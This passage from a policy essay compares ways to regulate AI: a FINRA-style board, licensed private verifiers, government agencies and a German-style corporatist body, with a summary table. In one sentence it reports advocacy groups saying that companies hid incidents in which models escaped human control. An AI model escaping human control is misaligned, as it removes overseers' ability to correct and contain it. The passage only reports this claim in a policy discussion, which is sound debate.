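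Keeping a test secret prevents attackers from using it as a guide, but it also prevents customers, patients or rival scientists from checking it. A corporatist body with a public vote would have difficulty using evidence from secret tests. It would need a few cleared experts on each bench to examine the evidence and advise the others.

### FINRA reconsiders its public majority

FINRA's current board is a favourable model for an AI regulator. According to FINRA, the board has twelve members of the public, ten people from the industry and the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with three seats for small firms, one for mid-sized firms and three for large ones. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) sets out part of this division. The twelve public governors have a majority of the 23 votes if they vote together.

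That arrangement followed a 1996 SEC finding that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly and that the market's own traders had undue influence over the organisation. The SEC made the organisation accept 14 commitments, including one to seat independent public representatives.

FINRA now wants to give industry the majority on its board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), a report by a small news site that draws on FINRA's filing and fact sheet of 2 November. The board would shrink to between 13 and 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. Excluding the chief executive, public governors would hold between 41.7 percent (five of 12) and 47.4 percent (nine of 19) of the seats.

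If everyone votes, industry governors who outnumber public governors by two can pass anything on their own, but with a lead of one they must persuade the chief executive or a public governor. On a board with five public governors, seven industry governors and the chief executive, a majority is seven, so the industry governors need no other votes. On a board with nine public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive, a majority is eleven, so they need one more. The same holds at every board size in between.

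FINRA argues for the change on the grounds that its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006, which removed the conflict that had caused the trouble. It adds that professional staff now decide on enforcement, independent panels hear disputed cases, and the audit committee would keep its public majority. It also argues that the proposal would make it easier for firms of different sizes to take part. The SEC published the proposal on 10 November and, with all extensions, could take until about July 2027 to decide.

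Critics had already doubted the existing majority. Stoltmann and Edwards argued in *FINRA Governance Review* that the structure let the industry exert substantial control even though FINRA called itself independent. A representative of PIABA, a bar association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, told a congressional hearing that FINRA was bowing to the industry in ways not seen since the 1990s, according to PIABA's *FINRA’s Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*. These lawyers earn their living from disputes with FINRA's members, so they are not neutral.

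The Cato Institute makes the opposite complaint, that the SEC has gradually taken over so much rule-making and review that the private regulator increasingly resembles an arm of the government. Both complaints may be partly true, since a regulator can follow its supervisor on formal rules and its members on everything the supervisor doesn't check.

FINRA's request shows that a public majority can come up for renegotiation thirty years after the scandal that produced it. An AI statute should therefore fix the division of seats in its own text, as Germany's Book V does, so that only the legislature can change it. This would also make a bad division harder to repair, but the industry would at least have to ask parliament for any change.

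Writing for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, Graham Steele argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace ...* (2026) that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but should not replace public oversight. He warns policymakers against a system that locks in the advantages of a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

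Steele's lesson from finance would also apply to a corporatist body whose developer bench faced only a weak opponent. Payers, however, would have a reason to resist rules that protect incumbents, because fewer developers would mean higher prices.

### Verifiers for hire

Another proposal would let developers choose their regulator. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete on price and the quality of their methods. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licence of any that let its clients cause too much harm.

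Developers choose a verifier in this arrangement, and nobody votes. The verifier's rules bind a developer by contract, but a developer that dislikes them can move to another verifier. The advantage is that verifiers can change a test within days and have a commercial reason to invent better ones. An agency that sets outcomes also doesn't need to understand every safeguard.

In 2025, California considered Senate Bill 813, under which the state attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. The bill did not become law that year. Its supporters have since promoted the approach to other legislatures, often under the name "independent verification organisations".

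The legal defence is the most questionable part. A developer would mainly want the certificate as protection against lawsuits, so it would look for the verifier that grants one most easily. If one verifier rejects a fifth of models and another a fiftieth, and both certificates have the same legal effect, the stricter verifier will lose its clients even if its judgments are better. The government could revoke the lenient verifier's licence, but it would first need evidence that this verifier's clients cause more harm, and catastrophes are too rare to provide that.

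European product safety law relies partly on certifiers paid by the manufacturers they check. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for that use, while the German certification company TÜV Rheinland kept certifying its quality system. The affair came to light after French surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures and inspectors visited the factory. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections, although they had to react to signs of trouble.

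An experiment in India showed that the incentive can be improved. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the environmental regulator of the state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors falsely reported far fewer factories as clean, and the factories went on to pollute less.

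Random assignment would work for AI too, but it removes the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on. Also, it worked in Gujarat because somebody could measure the smoke again. An AI body could likewise use private verifiers to check compliance with standards that others wrote.

### Standards written by government

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They asked senators to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and to let states go further than federal law.

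The twenty groups base their argument on companies' past conduct. They say companies have released products that endanger users and have not been fully open about incidents in which models escaped human control. Voluntary commitments cover only what the companies agree to. The groups would probably object to a corporatist body too, since it gives developers votes on their own rules, although they were writing about companies that set the rules by themselves.

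An agency has the simplest claim to democratic legitimacy of these arrangements. Officials decide, a minister or president answers for them, and courts can review the result. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons, but they are often very slow. In *Workplace Safety and Health*, the US Government Accountability Office (2012) examined 58 significant standards that the federal workplace safety agency issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years.

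The government can also act much faster, as it did with the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. Such decisions involve no published standard, so other developers learn little about how to avoid the same treatment. Thomas writes that informal negotiations ended the restrictions, and considers this improvised approach unsatisfactory for both sides.

He raises two further objections to an ordinary agency. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so safety standards may change with each election. He also estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly one million dollars a year, which Congress does not let agencies pay.

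The objection about politics is serious, but it also applies to the agency that would supervise a private regulator. The objection about pay is weaker than it sounds, because Congress has exempted several financial regulators from the normal civil service pay scale, and the agency that supervises national banks is funded by fees from those banks. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited researchers from leading developers without matching those developers' pay.

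Drug regulation shows that an agency can keep to a timetable. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that finance reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration. In return, the agency commits to targets, such as finishing nine out of ten standard reviews within ten months of accepting the application, and reports each year on whether it met them. Critics think the fees make the agency too eager to approve drugs. For AI, the more important difference between the agency and a standards committee is that the agency can require trials before a drug is sold, while a committee would have to ask for such evidence.

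### What the payers' votes would add

| Arrangement | Who decides | What binds | Speed so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | Experts by consensus, then national standards bodies | Voluntary, but following them brings a presumption of conformity | Requested in 2023, first set planned for late 2026 | Mostly expert agreement |
| Code of practice | Independent chairs; the Commission and member states judge adequacy | The Act binds everyone, the code only those who sign | Just over nine months | Developers' tests, with outside evaluators |
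| FINRA-like regulator | A board of public and industry governors; an agency approves the rules | All members, and membership is compulsory | SEC review of a FINRA rule takes at most 240 days; no AI body exists | Tests and examinations by its own staff |
| Licensed verifiers | The verifier that a developer chooses, within outcomes set by the state | The contract, and the need for a licence holder's approval | Untested for AI; a verifier could change a test in days | Each verifier's own methods |
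| Government agency | Officials | All companies that the law covers | Days for an order, often years for a rule | Whatever the agency can demand, some of it classified |
| Corporatist body | Payers and providers with equal votes, plus impartial members | Everyone in the field | Two months to eleven years in German health care | Graded studies from separate institutes |

Of these arrangements, only a corporatist body guarantees the organisations that pay for AI a share of the votes. In the others, customers can attend a standards meeting, comment on a draft code or write to a senator, but the people in charge can ignore them. On a corporatist body, with five votes and the right to make proposals, customers could force a decision on an unsafe practice that developers would rather not discuss. The reported Bessent plan suggests that some American banks would want this role.

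The German committee must also report to parliament every year on any deadlines it has missed and why. Joint committee 21 has no such duty to the European Parliament, so outsiders have had to track its delays through announcements and newsletters. A legislature could add a yearly report like this to any of the other designs at almost no cost, as the American drug reviews show. The payer bench is much harder to copy, because somebody must first organise the payers.

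The corporatist body compares badly on other points. FINRA's public governors can currently outvote the industry, whereas German patients have no vote. Thomas's regulator would have its own examiners inside the labs, while a corporatist body for AI would have no equivalent of Germany's sickness funds to enforce its rules. American limits on delegation also favour a design in which an agency approves every rule.

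Another advantage of the European code is that most leading developers already follow it. A legislature that wanted payers to have a say soon could require the Commission, or an American counterpart, to submit each revision of the code to a vote by organised customers and insurers, and to publish its reasons if it overrode them. Developers would still have a right to comment, as German drug makers do, and nobody would have to create a developers' association first. But the payers' vote would be only advisory, so they could not force a compromise, and that power is what makes a seat on the German bench worthwhile.
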